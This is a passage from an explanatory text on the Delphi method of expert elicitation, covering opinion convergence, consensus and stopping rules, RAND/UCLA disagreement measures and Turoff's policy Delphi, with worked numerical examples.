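Dalkey believed that the model explained only part of the improvement. The number of questions on which the whole group was more accurate than its holdouts rose from 94 in the first round to 125 in the second. He argued that convergence alone could not have caused this, because holdouts who began closer to the truth than the group would stay closer. The second row of the table is a counterexample. With the truth at 12.5, the group's error falls from 3.5 to 2.3 after feedback, while the holdouts' error stays at 2.5. The group can overtake the holdouts in this way whenever the truth lies between them. Some students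 may well have remembered something useful between rounds, but the rise from 94 to 125 does not prove it.

### Do the people who hold firm know more?

In the 1968 data, the first answers of holdouts, who kept their answers between rounds, tended to be more accurate than those of swingers, who changed theirs, and of the group as a whole. Dalkey also found that less accurate students were more likely to change their answers.

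Mulgrave and Ducanis found similar behaviour among teachers. They asked about matters such as class sizes and salaries, on which the teachers counted as experts, and about general almanac facts. Teachers whose answers fell outside the interquartile range changed them about ten percentage points less often on the school questions than on the almanac questions.

Mulgrave and Ducanis gave the teachers a test of dogmatism, expecting dogmatic people to change their answers less. Instead, roughly the most dogmatic quarter changed their answers more often than the least dogmatic. The researchers suggested that dogmatic people look to authority for support, and that the group median may have served as an authority. Whatever the explanation, the difference was related to temperament, which doesn't show whose answer is right.

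Confidence is also a doubtful guide to accuracy. *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (2013) reports a correlation of −0.03, effectively zero, between people's confidence in a first estimate and the size of their error. High confidence was an even poorer guide after people had seen someone else's estimate. Dalkey's finding could still hold, because people can keep an answer without feeling sure of it. But if people hold firm mainly because they are confident, holding firm may have little to do with knowledge.

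The condition is most likely to fail on questions that mislead people. If a panel is asked to name the capital of Australia, members who confidently answer "Sydney" have no reason to reconsider when they see that most others agree, while those who hesitate between Sydney and Canberra may switch to the majority answer. Misleading questions may be one reason why experiments with Delphi-like methods have had mixed results, as *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports.

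Some researchers have tried to use stubbornness to improve group estimates. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes calculating a group's estimate with special attention to people who resist its influence, and *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* cites evidence that selecting such people's predictions made groups more accurate. A Delphi convener should be careful here, since a panelist may also hold out because of a financial interest or because they did not read the feedback.

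### Agreement without any truth in it

The statistician Morris DeGroot published a more general model in 1974, in *Reaching a Consensus*. Each person has an estimate and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of everyone's estimates, including their own. Cerreia Vioglio writes the model as

xₜ = Wxₜ₋₁

Here *x* is the list of everyone's estimates at a given time, and each row of the table *W* holds the weights that one person uses, which add up to 1.

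Suppose Anna starts with an estimate of 10 and Ben with 20. Anna gives her own estimate a weight of 0.9 and Ben's 0.1. Ben gives his own 0.6 and Anna's 0.4. After one exchange, Anna is at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11, and Ben is at 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16. After two exchanges they are at 11.5 and 14, and after three at 11.75 and 13. The gap halves each time, and both approach 12.

The calculation doesn't use the true answer, so Anna and Ben will agree on 12 whether the truth is 12 or 50. Anna's estimate counts for 80% of the final figure and Ben's for 20% because she listens to him less than he listens to her. Similarly, if the same 40% of the earlier panel stayed at 10 every round, the group mean would fall from 16 to 14.8, 13.8 and 13.1, and eventually approach 10.

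*How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (2022) proves that a group's estimate is as accurate as possible only if each person's share of influence is exactly proportional to their accuracy. Anna would have to be four times as accurate as Ben to justify her 80% share. This is a stricter version of the condition that holdouts should know more, and no convener can expect a panel to meet it exactly.

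DeGroot's model usually, but not always, leads to agreement. In *Wisdom of the crowd*, a simulation of 300 people, most opinions quickly converge to nearly the same value, but people with no connection to the rest keep their own. Real panelists also stop changing their answers long before they all agree. Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) reports that most of the convergence in RAND's experiments took place between the first and second rounds. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* (2016) describes a similar slowdown in accuracy gains. People in groups of six estimated proportions, and their median error, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 in the first round to 10.0 in the second and 9.8 in the third.

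### What happened when the feedback was false

If the median influences people as strongly as the 1968 data suggest, they should follow a summary even when it is wrong. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975) tested this on 21 people in a transport planning class, who rated the importance of nine goals for a new road link. After each round, they saw a chart of the group's ratings and the mean for each goal.

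After the first round, the researchers falsified the chart for one goal (keeping construction and operating costs down) so that it showed a mean that was much too low. They chose this goal because the group seemed to agree on it, and they expected the false result to surprise people. A number of participants then lowered their ratings towards the false mean, though they could have ignored it or raised their ratings to pull the group back up.

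In the third round, the participants saw the real second-round ratings, and most of the effect disappeared. Scheibe and colleagues suggest that people returned to their original ratings once these no longer seemed so far from the group's. But the ratings stayed slightly lower for the rest of the study, with a mean of 6.14 in the first round and 5.86 in the fourth.

This was one goal in one small class, and no comparison group saw the true chart for it. But the false chart contained no arguments or facts about roads, so participants probably learned nothing from it except what they took to be their classmates' opinions. Some may have thought it reasonable to consider those opinions on a question of values.

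In a questionnaire at the end of the study, participants who had moved closest to the majority were less satisfied with the process and more likely to report trouble giving and taking ideas through the feedback. The researchers worried that anonymity might have encouraged people to give in "only on paper" while privately keeping their original views. A convener who plans to act on a panel's agreement may then find that some panelists do not support it.

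### Two experiments with opposite results

Later researchers studied the same problem under the name "the wisdom of crowds", the tendency of errors to cancel out when many people's estimates are combined. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts such as the population density of Switzerland. The students sat in groups of 12, gave five estimates for each question and earned money for accurate estimates. Between estimates, they saw the group's mean, everyone's individual estimates or nothing.

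With either kind of information, the estimates became much more alike, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The students also became more confident. People can improve individually while their group does not, because the squared error of the group's mean equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their answers. Lorenz and colleagues call this identity the diversity prediction theorem.

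For example, suppose three people answer 4, 10 and 16, and the truth is 12. Their mean is 10, so its squared error is 4. This equals the average individual squared error, 28, minus the variance, 24. If the answers converge to 9, 10 and 11, the average individual squared error falls to 4.67 and the variance to 0.67, so the squared error of the mean is still 4. The individual answers are now much closer to the truth on average, but the group's answer is no better, and the truth is no longer within the range of answers. A decision maker relying on that range would have done better with the first round's answers.

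Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, had a more favourable result. They randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, where everyone could see the answers of the same number of others; a centralised network, where one person had far more influence than the rest; or a control condition, where people revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's. Influence made the group's mean more accurate in the decentralised networks. Its effect in the centralised networks depended on how accurate the central person was, as Becker (2018) explains in a dissertation of the same title.

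Becker and colleagues also found that people whose answers were further from the truth tended to make larger revisions. This is the condition in Dalkey's model, and it explains how a group can improve when nobody in it knows who is right.

The two experiments may disagree partly because the Zurich sample was small. Each of the 12 sessions used each kind of information twice, which gave only 24 group answers per condition. If feedback had improved 64% of them, as it did with the medians that changed in 1968, about 15 would have got better and 9 worse. If answers were equally likely to get better or worse, at least 15 would improve by chance about 15% of the time. Lorenz and colleagues used other tests, but with so few groups they could easily have missed a modest gain.

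The choice of feedback also mattered. Switzerland's population density was 184 people per square kilometre and the students' median estimate was 130, but a few huge guesses raised the mean to 2,644. Students shown only the mean saw this inflated figure. The group's error still fell slightly in this condition, but Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to the skewed estimates. Most students had guessed too low, and the inflated mean happened to pull them upwards.

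In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of influence depended on how the first estimates were distributed. Groups did better with equal influence among members when the distribution was fairly symmetrical, but with unequal influence when a few estimates were enormous.

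Suppose nine people answer 100, one answers 10,000, and the truth is 150. The mean is 1,090. Now suppose the group's estimate gives one-third weight to the answer of one person picked at random and two-thirds to the mean. There is a nine-in-ten chance that this person answered 100, in which case the estimate falls to 760, which is still poor but better than 1,090. A Delphi would gain much less from this because it uses the median, which is already 100.

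Almaatouq and colleagues count Delphi among the relatively decentralised methods, which puts it closer to the networks in which Becker and colleagues found an improvement. However, panelists who refuse to change their answers still gain influence over the result, as Anna did over Ben. Most of this evidence comes from students and other volunteers answering factual questions. PH Gmünd, a German university of education, started its own experiment because it considered the evidence for collective intelligence in Delphi studies insufficient.

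A convener who doesn't know the true answer can't check whether the holdouts were right, but can compare their reasons with those of the swingers, who changed their answers. If the holdouts cite facts and the swingers mention only the median, the shift has some support. If neither group gives reasons, the convener should report the first-round median and interquartile range alongside the final ones, because panelists gave their first answers before seeing anyone else's.

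## Deciding when to stop and whether the panel agrees

Answers usually change most after the first feedback and less after that, so at some point another round is no longer worth the panel's time. The convener needs a stopping rule to decide when to end the study, and a consensus rule to decide how much agreement is enough to report that the panel agrees. People often confuse the two rules because many conveners stop once they have consensus. But a study can end in disagreement, and a panel can agree in the first round.

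### Three ways to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds. Panelists know from the start how much work to expect, and the convener can report disagreement as well as agreement. But the study may end while answers are still changing. Khodyakov and colleagues recommend this rule, but want the convener to decide beforehand how to handle items on which the panel never agrees.

Other conveners continue until the panel reaches consensus. Khodyakov and colleagues generally advise against this because it can force agreement that hides real differences. It also leaves the convener with no point at which to stop if the panel is truly divided.

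A third possibility is to stop once the answers are stable, meaning that they hardly change from one round to the next. The panel can then finish even if its members still disagree. The convener has to decide how little change counts as stable, and panelists must answer the same question at least twice.

The convener has to fix the stopping rule and the definition of consensus before the first answers arrive. Otherwise the convener can pick the definition that gives the most welcome result. Shang describes a reanalysis of published Delphi data in which the share of items that reached consensus ranged from 0% to 84%, depending on the definition. Choosing when to stop gives the convener similar freedom. Suppose an item has a 20% chance of passing the threshold in any round merely because a few panelists waver. A convener who checks after each of three rounds and stops at the first success has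 a 1 − 0.8³ = 49% chance of reporting consensus, if the rounds are independent. MacFarlane and Zierhut relay the remedy proposed in the reanalysis, which is to register the analysis plan in advance.

### Twelve answers on a nine-point scale

Suppose twelve panelists rate, from 1 to 9, how important it is for a city to add buses before it starts charging drivers. They answer 2, 2, 3, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9.

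Percentage agreement is the share of panelists whose answers fall within a stated band, here 7 to 9. Nine of the twelve panelists gave answers in that band, which is 75%, so the item passes a 75% rule but fails an 80% rule. With twelve panelists, an 80% rule requires at least ten of them, or 83%.

A consensus rule can also use the interquartile range. The lower quartile is halfway between 3 and 7, which is 5, and the upper quartile is 8, so the range is 3. According to Shang, researchers typically accept a range of up to 1 on a four- or five-point scale and up to 2 on a ten-point scale. The item's range of 3 exceeds both limits, so it fails by either standard.

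Suppose the two panelists who answered 2 drop out and the other ten repeat their answers. Nine of ten is 90%, the quartiles are 7 and 8, and the interquartile range is 1. The item now passes all of these rules, though nobody has changed their mind.

A convener can detect this by adding back the last answers of those who left, which gives 75% and a range of 3 again. Khodyakov and colleagues list this method, called "last observation carried forward", among the ways to handle missing answers. The people who left might have changed their minds had they stayed, so it is best to report the result with and without their answers.

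| Measure | All twelve | Both 2s drop out | One 7 changes to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share answering 7 or more | 75% | 90% | 67% |
| Median | 7 | 7.5 | 7 |
| Interquartile range | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| RAND/UCLA disagreement | No | No | Yes |

### A panel in two camps

None of the common measures is enough to rule out a split. Percentage agreement does not show whether the people outside the band answered 6 or 1. The interquartile range does not show how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. If ten panelists answer 8 and two answer 1, the range is zero and agreement is 83%, even if those two are the only bus passengers on the panel. The median can also hide a split, as it did for the nine panelists whose answers formed two clusters.

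The last row of the table comes from the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, which was designed to find such splits. Researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed it to judge which patients should have a medical procedure. Panelists rate each case from 1 to 9. Unless the panel disagrees, a median of 7 to 9 means "appropriate", 4 to 6 "uncertain" and 1 to 3 "inappropriate".

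The original disagreement rule counts the answers at each end of the scale. For a panel of 11 to 13, *Definitions of measurement of agreement for different panel sizes* defines disagreement as at least four answers from 1 to 3 and at least four from 7 to 9. The twelve panelists gave only three low answers, so they do not disagree under this rule. They even meet the method's separate test for agreement, which allows up to three answers outside the third of the scale that contains the median. If one panelist changed a 7 to a 3, the panel would count as disagreeing, although the median would still be 7.

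A newer version of the rule works for panels of any size, as *Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews* explains. The convener finds the 30th and 70th percentiles and subtracts one from the other to get the interpercentile range. The panel disagrees if this range is larger than

2.35 + 1.5 × A

where *A* is the distance between the midpoint of the two percentiles and 5, the middle of the scale. According to *Development of a core outcome set for behavioural weight management programmes*, the method's developers added the correction because the range that signalled disagreement was smaller when answers were symmetrical about the middle than when they were not. For instance, percentiles of 3.5 and 6.5 give a range of 3 and a limit of 2.35, so the panel disagrees. With percentiles of 5.5 and 8.5 the range is also 3, but the limit is 5.35, so it does not.

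When the range is close to the limit, a small change can reverse the verdict. In *Worked example of the RAND appropriateness method*, 28 answers have a median of 2 and percentiles of 2 and 6. The range of 4 only just exceeds the limit of 3.85, so the verdict is "no consensus". The verdict can also depend on how the software calculates percentiles. In the last column of the table, one common method gives 3 and 8, so the range is 5, the limit is 3.1, and the panel disagrees. Another common method, which interpolates between neighbouring answers, gives 4.2 and 8. The range is then 3.8, which is within the limit of 4.0, so the panel no longer counts as disagreeing.

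*An international RAND/UCLA expert panel to determine the optimal diagnosis and management*, a study of burns to the airways, follows the usual practice of classing any item with disagreement as "uncertain", whatever its median. The label therefore covers both a panel in which everyone is unsure and a panel split between two camps that are sure of opposite answers. Readers need a chart of the individual answers to tell these apart.

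### Agreement on rankings

If panelists rank items instead of rating them, the convener can use Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 for no overall agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Suppose *m* panelists rank *n* items. The convener adds up the ranks that each item received, subtracts the average total from each item's total, and squares and sums the differences to get *S*. Then

W = 12S ÷ [m²(n³ − n)]

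Suppose four panelists rank six bus improvements, A to F. Two rank them A, B, C, D, E, F, and the other two rank them C, B, A, D, E, F. The rank totals are 8, 8, 8, 16, 20 and 24, with an average of 14. *S* is 248, and *W* is 12 × 248 ÷ (16 × 210), or 0.89, which suggests strong agreement. The panelists agree about the bottom three items, but they are evenly divided between A and C for first place, which matters if the city can afford only one improvement.

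A low *W* is ambiguous too. If half the panel ranks the items in exactly the reverse order of the other half, every item has the same rank total and *W* is 0. With a large panel, random rankings would also give a *W* near 0.

Some measures of consensus also rise when panelists follow one another. Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015), in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, simulated a three-round Delphi 1,000 times and scored how strongly each index depended on features of the study, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Seven of the nine indices scored between 0.20 and 0.50 for dependence on panelists' readiness to conform. The interquartile range scored only 0.08, but it depended most on panel size, at 0.40. A narrow range may therefore not indicate the same level of agreement in a panel of six as in a panel of fifty.

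### Measuring change between rounds

Stability can refer to the group's answers or to each person's. Suppose one of the twelve panelists moves from 3 to 7 and another from 7 to 3. The median, quartiles and percentage agreement stay the same, but two people have reversed their opinions. The convener needs to match each panelist's answers across rounds to detect these changes.

Khodyakov and colleagues describe answers as stable when two successive rounds are "not significantly different". This is a weak test for a small panel. Suppose five of the twelve panelists raise their ratings and nobody lowers one. If rises and falls were equally likely, all five changes would go in the same direction 6.25% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). That is above the usual 5% limit, so a common test such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test would find no significant difference, although almost half the panel has moved the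 same way. Reporting how many people changed their ratings, in which direction and by how much is more informative.

In *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, Holey, Feeley and colleagues (2007) tested whether a few basic statistics could show when to stop. They asked 12 students of nursing, occupational therapy and physiotherapy, in three rounds by email, about eight statements on teamwork. The students said how far they agreed with each statement, commented if they wished and ranked the statements by importance.

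The researchers measured stability with weighted kappa, which compares each person's ranks in two rounds and corrects for matches expected by chance. Large changes count more than small ones, and a value of 1 means that nobody changed a rank. The average kappa over the eight statements was 0.57 between the first and second rounds and 0.66 between the second and third. Kappa rose for five statements and fell for three. The standard deviation of the importance ranks was lower in the third round than in the first for all eight.

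Holey and colleagues conclude that the students moved towards consensus and stability, but part of this movement may have come from the researchers rewording some statements between rounds to bring the panel closer to consensus. On one statement, 42% of the students disagreed at first and none did at the end. Some may have changed their minds, while others may have been responding to wording that was easier to accept.

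The dropout problem occurred with another statement. Seven students agreed with it in each round, but two of the twelve students missed the second round, so agreement went from 58% to 70% and back to about 58%. Both disagreed when they returned in the third round. A convener who had stopped after the second round could have wrongly reported that agreement was growing.

The researchers also took a falling number of comments as a sign of consensus, though tired people write fewer comments too. The content of the students' comments was more revealing. In the third round, new themes appeared in the comments on the four least important statements, even though the spread of those statements' ranks had narrowed since the first round. Holey and colleagues suggest continuing until panelists have no new points to make, which is a useful check on the figures.

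### What conveners usually do

Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014), in *Defining consensus*, reviewed a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. Of these, 98 set out to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it, 64 of them in advance. Percentage agreement was the most common definition, with a median threshold of 75%. The researchers concluded that they had reached consensus in 86 studies, but they had set a threshold beforehand in only 42 of those. Seventy studies stopped after a set number of rounds, and consensus played a part in the decision to stop in only 23.

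In a larger review, *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, Schifano and Niederberger (2025) examined 287 studies published between 2018 and 2021. Of these, 81% included percentage agreement in their definition of consensus. The median threshold was again 75%, but 70% and 80% were both more common, and thresholds ranged from 40% to 100%.

It is hard to tell whether practice has improved. Schifano and Niederberger included only studies that defined consensus, so they could not show whether more researchers now define it. Researchers reported setting the definition in advance in 36% of the studies, but did not make clear when they had set it in 61%. The reason for stopping was unclear in 46%. Where researchers gave a reason, it was most often the number of rounds (30% of all the studies), followed by consensus (23%) and stability (9%).

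*Delphi Consensus in Otolaryngology*, a 2025 review of studies on ear, nose and throat medicine, found similar gaps. Only 19 articles had an explicit study protocol, compared with 63 that gave the background to the project. Without a protocol, readers cannot check whether the researchers set their rule before seeing the results. The reporting recommendations in *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, which were themselves developed through a Delphi, require researchers to state both the stopping rule and the definition of consensus.

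The popularity of 75% is not evidence that it is the right threshold. Shang suggests 70% to 80% for most questions and 90% to 100% for those that need great precision, such as guidelines on end-of-life care. That is sensible, but the threshold should also depend on whether it would be worse to include an item wrongly or to leave one out wrongly. The convener needs a high threshold if wrongly including an item could harm patients, but a low one loses fewer good ideas when the panel is only drawing up a list for further study.

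### How many rounds, and who gives in

Three rounds are most common. Schifano and Niederberger found that 54% of studies used three, 36% used two and the longest used eight. They recommend no more than three, partly to keep panelists motivated, and Khodyakov and colleagues also think three are generally enough. But if the first round only collects ideas, three rounds leave two sets of ratings and one chance to respond to feedback on them. A third set of ratings is most useful when many answers changed between the first two, because it shows whether the answers have settled.

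Longer studies can produce agreement through fatigue. Shang warns that frustrated panelists may eventually agree just to end the process. Schifano and Niederberger likewise list answering just to end the Delphi as one way panelists may avoid the effort of a proper judgement. The incentive is strongest if panelists know that the rounds will continue until they agree, because a dissenter can then spare everyone further rounds by giving in, which is not possible when the number of rounds is fixed.

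The feedback may add to this pressure. Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment by Barrios and colleagues in which participants were more likely to move towards the group's opinion when they saw that agreement was above 75%. Schifano and Niederberger know of no other study of this effect, but the result is a reason to question the advice of Khodyakov and colleagues that feedback should indicate which items have reached consensus. The convener can show panelists how the answers are distributed and wait until after the last round to reveal which items reached consensus.

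No statistic can distinguish panelists who were persuaded from those who gave in. The convener can compare the reasons panelists give, and can end the last questionnaire by asking whether they would support the result in public. If several panelists changed their ratings but say they would not support the result publicly, the convener should report that beside the percentage who agree.

### Two recent sets of rules

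Blades, Biddle and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable solutions to address antibody validation failures*, asked how laboratories, journals, funders and manufacturers could stop researchers from relying on untested antibodies, which are proteins used to detect other proteins in a sample. Panelists rated each proposed action from 1 to 9 for effectiveness and for feasibility by 2030. The team accepted an action if both medians were at least 7 and neither set of ratings showed disagreement under the RAND/UCLA rule. They rejected it if both medians were 3 or less, again without disagreement.

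The researchers did not fix the number of rounds in advance. They planned to continue while items remained uncertain or disputed and further feedback might plausibly change the ratings. This allowed them to stop without agreement on everything, but someone had to judge whether more feedback was likely to make a difference. They stopped after two rounds, with 32 panelists in the first and 30 in the second. The panel had accepted 15 of the 33 actions and rated another 15 as effective but of uncertain feasibility. Ten of the 33 were new in the second round, so panelists rated them only once and nobody could check whether those ratings were stable.

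Blades and colleagues also stated how they calculated percentiles and how they classed medians that fell between two categories. They classed a median of 6.5 as uncertain, whereas the study of airway burns classed it as appropriate.

Ng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)*, used percentage agreement to choose items for a checklist on reporting studies of publications and citations. An item needed 80% of first-round ratings to fall between 7 and 9 for inclusion, or between 1 and 3 for exclusion. They justified this threshold by citing Diamond and colleagues, who had found that 75% was common, and chose a higher one to make their findings more solid. However, they describe 1 to 3 as "essential" and 7 to 9 as "non-essential", which contradicts their stated rule.

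Ng and colleagues planned three rounds but held two because only two items still lacked consensus. They also replaced the second online questionnaire with a meeting in Berlin, so 145 people took part in the first round and 16 in the second. They list both changes as departures from their registered protocol. Their rule was to leave out any item that never reached 80% either way.

The twelve answers about buses, with a median of 7 and no disagreement, would meet the standard that Blades and colleagues set for each of their two scales, but their 75% agreement would fall short of the threshold that Ng and colleagues set.

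In both studies, most of the agreement came before any feedback. After the first round, Blades and colleagues accepted 11 of their 15 actions, and Ng and colleagues accepted 24 of the 29 items that passed. Neither team asked panelists to rate these again. This saved work, but Schifano and Niederberger point out that nobody can check whether a judgement is stable once the item is removed from later rounds. The panelists had rated these items without seeing one another's answers, so both studies relied on simple pooling with a threshold for most of what they accepted.

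## Deciding what the agreement is for

Dalkey and Helmer wanted "the most reliable opinion consensus" of their experts, and many conveners since have treated agreement as the mark of a successful study. Agreement may be evidence that the answer is true, may give a decision maker a single figure to work with, and may make people more willing to act on the answer. A panel can provide one of these without the others, so the convener needs to know which of them the study is for.

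### Agreement as evidence

Agreement is the strongest evidence when panelists reach it independently. The planner in the earlier example gives a new technology an even chance of arriving in time, and consults experts who say yes to 80% of the technologies that arrive in time and 30% of those that don't. Each independent "yes" multiplies the odds of arrival by 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or 8/3. Each independent "no" multiplies them by 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or 2/7. If seven of ten experts say yes and three say no, the odds are (8/3)⁷ × (2/7)³, or about 22 to 1, a 96% chance.

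Now suppose the three dissenters see the result and switch to "yes" only because most of the others said yes. A planner who counted ten independent votes would put the odds at (8/3)¹⁰, or about 18,000 to 1. But nobody has learned anything about the technology since the first round, so the odds should still be 22 to 1. If the three switched because another panelist told them about a relevant finding, that finding is evidence, but the planner should count it once, not as three extra votes.

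Panelists' answers can converge even without feedback. In 1967, Dalkey described an experiment in which 23 people answered twenty almanac questions and received feedback, while 11 others reconsidered their answers without any. The two groups converged by a comparable amount on all but two questions. Dalkey concluded that "rethinking" had played a major part, but could not say how much of the convergence in a Delphi came from rethinking, from information or from social pressure.

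Even close agreement among separate answers is a poor guide to how accurate the median is on any one question. In the 1968 experiments, Dalkey found a correlation of only 0.26 between the spread of the answers and the error of the median, so differences in spread accounted for about 7% of the variation in error. The relationship became clear only when he averaged the errors of many questions with a similar spread. A convener with 200 forecasts can expect those with narrow ranges to be more accurate on average, but shouldn't rely much on the narrow range of a single forecast.

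### One figure, and people who will accept it

A panel can produce a single figure without agreeing, because the statistical group response only summarises the last answers. Whether that figure is useful depends on the decision. Suppose half of a panel expects a city's cameras to be working in 6 months and the other half expects 18. The median is 12 months. If the council orders its extra buses for month 12, they will arrive 6 months late or 6 months early, whichever half is right. The council would do better to ask the supplier for a flexible delivery date. Dalkey saw it as a major advantage that a group response replaces diverging opinions with "a single representative opinion", but he left open whether decision makers should use the full distribution instead.

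Dalkey also wrote that panels accept the results of a Delphi more readily than a consensus reached through direct discussion. He based this on his own experience and that of other practitioners, and gave no measurements. He conceded that systematic procedures give the results an "air of objectivity" that may be spurious. Sackman, in *Delphi Assessment* (1974), later called the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Agreement does not guarantee acceptance. In the transport planning class, those who had moved closest to the majority were less satisfied.

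Panelists' acceptance is also weak evidence that people outside the panel, such as the drivers who will have to work a new bus timetable, will accept the result. *Delphi: A Democratic and Cost-Effective Method of Consensus Generation in Transplantation* defines consensus in a way that suits this purpose better than a percentage threshold such as 80%, which a study can meet without addressing objections. The definition requires general agreement, though not unanimity, and a fair hearing for objections. Someone has to consider every comment and tell each objector what happened to the objection and why, and members can then change their votes after reading the comments.

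### Questions of value

Agreement is hardest to interpret when a question may have no true answer. Dalkey had tested Delphi only on factual questions, but organisations were already using it for value judgements, for example by asking managers to divide 100 points among a company's objectives. He observed that managers who divide the points would hardly accept that any other division was just as good, so they seem to presume theirs is in some sense correct.

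Dalkey proposed three signs that a panel was estimating something real. The answers should not be spread evenly over the scale or clustered at both ends, they should converge after feedback, and two similar panels should reach similar results. Convergence is the weakest of these signs, since some of the transport planning students moved towards a false mean. Dalkey mentioned some evidence that feedback produces very little convergence when people are only saying how they feel.

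Answers clustered at both extremes would fail Dalkey's test, but that split may be the study's most useful result for a policymaker.

### Turoff's policy Delphi

In 1969 Murray Turoff, a physicist and analyst at the US Office of Emergency Preparedness, introduced a design for finding such splits, which he published in 1970. *The Policy Delphi* (Turoff, 1975) defines a policy issue as one on which "there are no experts, only informed advocates and referees". An engineer can estimate how a road charge would affect traffic, but that estimate does not settle whether the city should have one. Turoff therefore wanted the panel to produce the strongest opposing views and the evidence for each, and to leave the decision to whoever was responsible for it. He suggested a panel of 10 to 50 people, whose results a small committee could then use to work out a policy.

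The convener chooses panelists because they disagree. For the road charge, the panel might include shopkeepers, a bus operator, a delivery firm and residents from both sides of the boundary. Turoff also advises adding a couple of people who tend to have unexpected ideas. At least two people should run the study so they can check each other, and ideally one of them knows the subject but has not taken a side.

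The convener first states the issues and options and finds out where panelists stand. Panelists then explain their disagreements, evaluate one another's reasons and reconsider the options. In principle this takes five rounds, but most conveners cut one or two by preparing a list of options in advance and asking for positions and assumptions together. Turoff wanted at least four rounds when panelists feel strongly about the issues. Such panelists tend to assume after the first vote that their opponents have misunderstood, and write a few remarks to correct them. They start to argue carefully only after the third questionnaire shows them that the other side also thinks it has valid points.

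Panelists use four scales, each with four points.

| Scale | What panelists rate | Top of the scale | Bottom of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirability | Options | Extremely beneficial, and justified on its own merits | Extremely harmful, and not justifiable |
| Feasibility | Options | Nothing stands in the way, technically or politically | Unworkable |
| Importance | Arguments | Bears directly on the main issue | Not worth considering |
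| Confidence | Arguments | Low risk of being wrong | No use as a basis for a decision |

These ratings can help show what kind of disagreement the panel has. If a shopkeeper and a bus operator disagree about whether the charge would reduce traffic, a better forecast might settle the matter. It won't help if both expect traffic to fall by a fifth but only the bus operator finds the charge desirable. Turoff considered it essential to separate disagreements about facts from conflicts of interest, and warned that people are not always aware of their own motives. The feasibility scale makes this harder because it combines technical and political obstacles. A low rating could mean that the cameras won't work or that voters won't accept them, so it would be better to ask about each separately.

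None of the scales has a neutral point, although panelists can always answer "no judgment". Turoff thought that neutral answers add little to a policy debate and wanted to make people take a position. But a panelist who sees the benefits and drawbacks as equal has to join one side or give no rating, so the panel can look more divided than it is.

After the votes, the convener lists the options by desirability and the arguments for each by importance. The convener also marks the items that split the panel into two camps, scattered it across the scale or left most people unable to judge. To rank items by how far groups differ, Turoff recommends an index that J. B. Schneider proposed in an article on policy Delphis. The convener averages each group's ratings, then adds up the differences between every pair of averages. If shopkeepers rate an option 3.5 on average, residents 2.5 and bus passengers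 1.5, the index is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. If the averages are 2.6, 2.5 and 2.4, it is 0.4. The index does not show splits within a group, because ten shopkeepers who answer 1 and ten who answer 4 average 2.5, the same as ten who answer 2 and ten who answer 3.

In 1970, the Office of Emergency Preparedness and RAND used this approach to study civil defence. Panelists chose between phrases such as "should" and "should not" in the statements and developed the best arguments for each side. They started with about seventy items and wrote roughly eight times as much material as they received. In another early study, about 80 people from San Mateo County, California, said how far they agreed with options for their county's government. The study produced new options and showed where people agreed, but Turoff criticised it for not exploring why they disagreed elsewhere.

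A policy Delphi can end in agreement, and Turoff warned sponsors that nobody can guarantee that it won't in an honest study. Some panels start out agreeing and end up divided because they discover that the issue is more complicated than they thought. Turoff also warned that when a convener ignores a strong minority, its members often drop out, leaving an "artificial" consensus.

When the convener has recruited opponents, the study can show which arguments each side relies on and how the other side answers them. The size of each camp means very little, because it depends largely on whom the convener recruited. A panel with ten supporters and ten critics of a road charge does not show that the city is evenly divided.

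### Later designs that look for differences

A later way to study disagreement is the Argument Delphi, in which the convener deliberately sets experts' arguments against one another. *System's Crisis Resilience as a Societal Crisis* used it to study the Finnish health system. The researchers wanted to "fertilize dissensus" so that panelists would defend and criticise the system's usual assumptions and expose its weak points. They were more interested in the written arguments than in the ratings. The method suits a search for overlooked weaknesses, but repeatedly presenting a panel with contrasts may make small differences look like opposing camps.

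*The determinants of a resilient food system for Finland in the 2020s* used cluster analysis to look for camps in the ratings themselves. The software starts with each panelist separate and joins the two whose answers are most alike. It then keeps joining the most similar panelists or groups until everyone is in one group. The convener has to choose the step at which the groups are most meaningful. This can reveal camps that cut across professions, which a comparison of shopkeepers with residents would miss. But the procedure produces groups even when opinions vary smoothly, so the convener should check that each camp also gives distinct reasons.

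If the groups are known beforehand, the convener can run them separately. In *A modified Delphi method to elicit and compare perceptions of industry trends*, each group listed the trends affecting an industry, and the researchers compared the lists without trying to reconcile them. They suggested that differences between such lists could help explain why a firm struggles to agree on a new business model.

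A study called a "policy Delphi" no longer necessarily looks for disagreement. *Primary, secondary and tertiary prevention of long-term benzodiazepine receptor agonists use*, a Belgian study of sedatives, is labelled a policy Delphi but uses preset percentages to grade the consensus on each item as high, moderate or low. Readers need to look at what the panelists were asked to do as well as the label.

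### What a consensus figure can hide

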